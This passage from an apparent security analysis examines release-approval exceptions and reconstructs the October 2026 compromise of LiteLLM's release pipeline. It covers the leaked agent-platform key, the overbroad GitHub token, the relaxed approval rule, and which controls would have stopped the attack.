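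Requiring a reviewer's approval would address much of the objection without any bypass. GitHub lets a project name up to six people or teams as reviewers for each environment, and one approval is enough. Aldine could list its on-call security team, prevent engineers from approving jobs they started themselves, and turn off the administrator exemption. The Saturday repair would then need approval from one other person. Approval wouldn't fix a broken scanner, so the on-call team would also need the authority to grant an exception for one image, identified by its digest, for a few hours.

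A very small company may have nobody else to ask at 3 a.m. It could let the engineer publish alone, then automatically restore the previous version if no colleague confirms the release by the next day. But if the release is a security repair, restoring the previous version would bring the flaw back. It is safer to leave a repair running, block further releases, and keep alerting people until someone has reviewed it.

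Emergency access should also skip as few checks as possible. If the malware scanner breaks, the release should still go through the signature check, which still works and takes little time compared with the outage. If the emergency route switches off every check, attackers have a strong reason to cause or fake an emergency.

Expiry can also cause an outage if the exception lets servers load an unsigned model, because each server checks the model again when it starts. If the exception expires during a rush of customers, Aldine's existing servers keep working, but it can't add new ones. The owner of such an exception needs a warning several days ahead and a signed model ready to replace the unsigned one. Kliukovkin's reporting-only mode needs the same precautions because it also lets unsigned models load. When an exception only lets a new release through the gate, its expiry affects later releases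 but not the running service.

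## How the weaknesses combined in the LiteLLM release of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release pipeline published a malicious version of its library, 1.107.0. In March, an attacker had used a stolen PyPI token to bypass the pipeline. This time the attacker took control of the pipeline, so the malicious version had a valid signature.

The most reliable account is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* by Jensen and Wang (2026), who are LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers. They published it on October 23 to replace the company's first-day updates, which were partly wrong. Early press coverage, such as *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), correctly reported that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the release. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users,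 records the early theory that the attacker had found developers' tokens in the logs of a LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang give a different explanation of how the attacker got them.

The attacker replaced a Python package and some container images but did not alter model weights. The attack is therefore good evidence about credentials and approvals, but not about how well companies check model files.

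### From a leaked key to an owner's token

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's deployment of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed and used a force-push to replace the branch's history with a version that lacked the file. They also recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

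Like a deleted file, an overwritten commit can remain available, in this case to anyone who has its identifier. Jensen and Wang link to the file at what appears to be the overwritten commit. The key was still valid 136 days later, on October 10, when the attacker used it to enter the platform. Jensen and Wang don't say when the attacker found the key.

The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose the code they wrote to GitHub repositories. LiteLLM had given the platform a token from GitHub's command-line tool that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation, although a service account with permission to propose changes would have been enough. The owner's token let the attacker change every repository the company had, along with the rules that protected them.

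Two-factor authentication offered no protection at this point because GitHub issues such a token after the user has passed the second check. On the website, an owner has to confirm her identity again before making sensitive changes, but GitHub doesn't require this when someone uses the token.

The attacker then used the owner's token to collect more credentials. By adding commits to temporary branches of internal repositories, they started workflows that sent CI/CD secrets to an outside address. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates this to 22:11 UTC on October 10 and reports that the attacker deleted the records of both workflow runs minutes later. The stolen secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker used other stolen tokens to get into several internal systems, where they mainly looked for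 keys to AI providers' services.

The agent platform's token could be used to change every step that built or published LiteLLM. An inventory of the release steps could still easily have left the platform out, because it didn't build or publish the library itself.

### The morning of October 21

LiteLLM keeps its release workflow in a repository called project-releaser, separate from the library's code. The workflow fetches the code, builds the package and images, and publishes them. The attacker wanted the workflow to fetch the code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen.

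The attacker had several stolen identities and first tried to disguise the change as an ordinary proposal with an ordinary approval. But project-releaser restricted who could approve changes, and the attacker couldn't get the proposal merged. They then used the owner's token to override and disable the restrictions, and pushed the change directly.

The times below come from The Hacker News, except for the moment when LiteLLM learned of the attack, which Jensen and Wang give.

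| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes after the PyPI upload |
|---|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the source repository | 91 to 31 before |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes 1.107.0 on PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images | 7 |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs | 14 |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 27 |
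| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release | About 80 |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the version | 104 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images or pointing their tags to clean ones | 161 |

The first override came at 3:08 a.m. Pacific time. The images stayed available for almost an hour longer than the package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry.

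In March, 79 minutes passed between the upload and the first report, and another 72 before PyPI quarantined the package. In October these intervals were 27 and 77 minutes. An outside researcher spotted the attack much sooner than in March, but the response after the report was no faster. The comparison is rough because The Hacker News doesn't specify who received Machluf's report.

### The relaxed approval rule

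LiteLLM normally required two people, or at least two accounts, for a release. An authorised engineer started it, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approved it. Under that rule, the two engineers' tokens would have been enough to start a release but not to approve one.

The company had relaxed the rule that same week. It wanted to publish more often for a while and to add bug fixes to older versions, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's, so GitHub recorded two different accounts, although the attacker controlled both.

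Jensen and Wang were writing on a Friday and the attack was on a Wednesday, so the relaxed rule could have been in force for only a few days when it did harm. Temporary bypasses are usually dangerous because they stay in place, but a 14-day expiry, like the one Aldine set for its scanner exception, would not have closed this one in time.

A narrower exception might have helped. LiteLLM raises the middle version number for weekly releases and the last number for urgent fixes, so an exception limited to urgent fixes would have excluded 1.107.0. This is an inference, and LiteLLM might have rejected such a limit because it also wanted more frequent releases. Alerting the security team whenever the exception was used would have had fewer drawbacks, but someone would have had to be awake to read the alert.

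It is uncertain how much the relaxed rule contributed. Jensen and Wang admit that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the device requirement. They believe the attacker chose the engineers' tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. The attacker had owner access for more than a week before the change and published only afterwards. This timing is consistent with an attacker who was waiting for an easier opportunity, but also with one who spent the time looking for AI keys and knew nothing about the device. The relaxed rule made the attack less conspicuous, but nothing published so far shows that the attack depended on it.

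### Downloads and stolen credentials

Version 1.107.0 installed a credential stealer and a backdoor that let the attacker run more code. Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran every time Python started on the machine. One of the March versions had worked the same way. According to the Korean summary, users should delete the malicious files before installing a clean version, presumably because Python's package installer is a Python program and running it would start the malware again.

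*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. It also refers to tens of thousands of affected users, but a download count can't establish how many users were affected. Over 104 minutes, 49,000 downloads come to about 470 a minute, compared with about 780 a minute for the March versions. The rate may be lower because more users have pinned their versions since March, because traffic has changed, or because Wiz counts downloads differently from PyPI.

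The figure leaves out people who got the malware through a container image. Anyone who started LiteLLM from the "latest" tag between 11:46 and 14:20 could have received the malicious version, as could users of two older moving tags. LiteLLM reports that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected.

About four and a half hours after the upload, and almost three hours after PyPI quarantined the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on someone else's account at the owner's expense. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

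### What the spring controls did

Most of the controls LiteLLM added after the March attack seem to have worked as designed in October. The judgments in the last two columns are largely inferences from Jensen and Wang's account. LiteLLM published its own assessment on October 30 in a post called *What we are changing after October 21*.

| Control | What it was meant to stop | Did it work as designed? | Why it didn't prevent 1.107.0 |
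|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environments | A compromised test or scanner reading publishing secrets | No sign that it failed | The attacker changed the release workflow itself |
| Separate release repository | People who work on the library changing how LiteLLM publishes it | Yes, its approval rules blocked the first attempt | An owner could override the rules |
| Trusted publishing on PyPI | Uploads from outside the release workflow | Apparently | The upload came from the release workflow |
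| Fewer secrets in CI/CD | One compromised job exposing many credentials | Only partly | Jobs could still reach two engineers' tokens |
| Staging branch and required scans | Bad code entering the library's main branch | The attack didn't test it | The malicious code came from another repository |
| Signed images | Images that LiteLLM's pipeline hadn't made | Yes | The pipeline made and signed the malicious image |
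| Fixed version tags on Docker images | Someone replacing an older image | Apparently, since earlier versions stayed safe | The attacker published a new version |

Trusted publishing probably made the attack harder. The March attacker needed only a PyPI token, whereas the October attacker had to gain enough access to change the release workflow and run it. But PyPI checks which workflow is uploading, not where that workflow got its source code, so everything it checked in October would have been genuine.

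LiteLLM kept a separate repository for releases, but some of the same accounts could control both release and development work. The owner's account had power over both repositories, and anyone who stole engineers' tokens from jobs in the development repositories could also start and approve a release. The separation would have worked only if the people who publish releases had used separate accounts for that work, with credentials that never appeared in a development job.

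According to LiteLLM's *may townhall updates*, every change proposed to the library had to go through an automated security review, but the company still planned to extend one of its scanners to project-releaser. That scanner, zizmor, looks for security flaws in GitHub workflows. Even if the company had added it by October, it probably wouldn't have flagged a changed repository name. The attacker also pushed the final change without a merged proposal.

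LiteLLM published that update on May 26, the day before the master key leaked. Much of the work it reported concerned flaws in the product, and LiteLLM had patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks. Fixing the library's flaws is worthwhile, but it could not have helped here because the attacker made the pipeline build something other than the library.

On the first day, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Its final report doesn't support the word "independent", because the owner's token was enough to disable the branch rules and could also have removed the device requirement. Another rule that the same account could switch off would have added little protection.

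### Which single change would have broken the chain

These answers are inferences, because nobody can rerun the attack with one control changed. They also assume the attacker had no other way in.

Revoking the master key would have kept the attacker out of the agent platform. This was the easiest fix, since the key belonged to an experimental tool and staff already knew it had leaked. They had 136 days to do it. They would have caught the mistake if they had tried the old key and closed the incident only once the platform rejected it.

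A narrower GitHub token could also have stopped the attack, depending on what it allowed. If LiteLLM had given the agents a token that could create branches and edit workflow files but had no owner rights, the attacker might still have stolen the two engineers' tokens with a malicious workflow. But the attacker could not then have got past project-releaser, where the proposal had failed and only an owner could override the rules.

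Even so, the attacker might still have been able to use two engineers' tokens to get malicious code approved in the real LiteLLM repository, and then release it under the relaxed rule. The code would have had to pass the required scans, and the change would have stayed in a public repository, where someone might have noticed it. Blocking this route too would have required preventing the agents' token from editing workflows or reaching repositories that the agents didn't work on.

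The device rule would have stopped an attacker who had only the engineers' tokens. An attacker with the owner's token could have switched the rule off first, so it would only have added a step. A stronger version would put the final approval somewhere the GitHub owner can't change it. For example, the office device could hold a separate key and sign each release with it. This would protect only customers who check for the signature and refuse releases without it.

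Because the attacker could edit project-releaser, a line there telling the workflow to reject every source except BerriAI/litellm could have been deleted in the same push that changed the source repository. The check would have to run outside the GitHub organisation. An in-toto layout could name the permitted source step, provided that LiteLLM kept the layout's signing key off GitHub and a separate system verified the release before publication.

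Revocation was therefore the surest way to break this chain, but a token with narrow permissions would have been better general protection, because it would also have limited the damage if the platform had leaked its credentials another way.

Even without these changes, an alert might have helped. The attacker began overriding branch protection 91 minutes before the upload, and had deleted workflow records eleven days earlier. Either event could have prompted an investigation. But an alert at 3:08 a.m. is useful only if it wakes someone who can stop a release, and LiteLLM struggled to reach the right people later that morning.

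### Repairs

LiteLLM first locked its public registries so that nobody could publish more images. Once it suspected that GitHub accounts were compromised, it removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched, and temporarily made that account an owner. It also assumed that the attacker had all of the company's credentials and began revoking them, including those for outside vendors. Revoking one key in May would have been far less disruptive.

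On October 23 the company replaced the key that signed its container images. The old key had signed a malicious image, so LiteLLM tells customers to trust that key only for images published before version 1.107.0. The company began publishing releases signed with the new key on October 24.

Customers also needed a way to tell whether the new key was genuine. LiteLLM distributed it through GitHub, where an attacker had held owner rights days before. On October 30 the company announced that GitHub now showed the commit containing the key as verified, and it published the key's fingerprint so that customers could check their copy against it.

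Two later measures could make the library safer, but neither would stop someone with an owner's token from changing the release workflow. A private registry, available since November 12, gives customers fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before LiteLLM publishes them. Trail of Bits reviewed the code for vulnerabilities and proposed fixes.

On November 2, LiteLLM announced changes to how often it releases new versions and a trial of a long-term support version. If those changes reduce the number of rushed releases, they will also reduce the pressure that led the company to relax its approval rule.

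### Would keyless signing have exposed the release?

LiteLLM has used keyless signing since November 15, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. A valid signature now names the release workflow on the main branch of project-releaser. If LiteLLM had used this method in October, the malicious image would probably have passed signature verification.

The attacker changed the release process and then ran it from LiteLLM's own repository. The identity GitHub confirmed would have included project-releaser, the correct workflow and, most likely, the main branch. Jensen and Wang don't name the branch, but the attacker had to override its protection, which suggests it was the branch LiteLLM normally releases from. If the attacker had used a different branch, a customer who checked the exact identity would have seen a mismatch. The identity doesn't include the lookalike repository's name.

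Keyless signing would have made the response easier. LiteLLM would have had no stored signing key to replace, and customers would not have had to install a new one. The public log would also have kept a record of the signature after the attacker deleted the workflow runs.

Provenance that named the source repository could have exposed the release if customers or their software had compared that name with the real one closely enough to notice a hyphen. But LiteLLM's release workflow belongs to the project-releaser repository and fetches the library from another, so a record that GitHub generates automatically might name only project-releaser. The workflow could add the second repository to the record itself, but an attacker who controls the workflow could then write "BerriAI/litellm" there while building from the copy.
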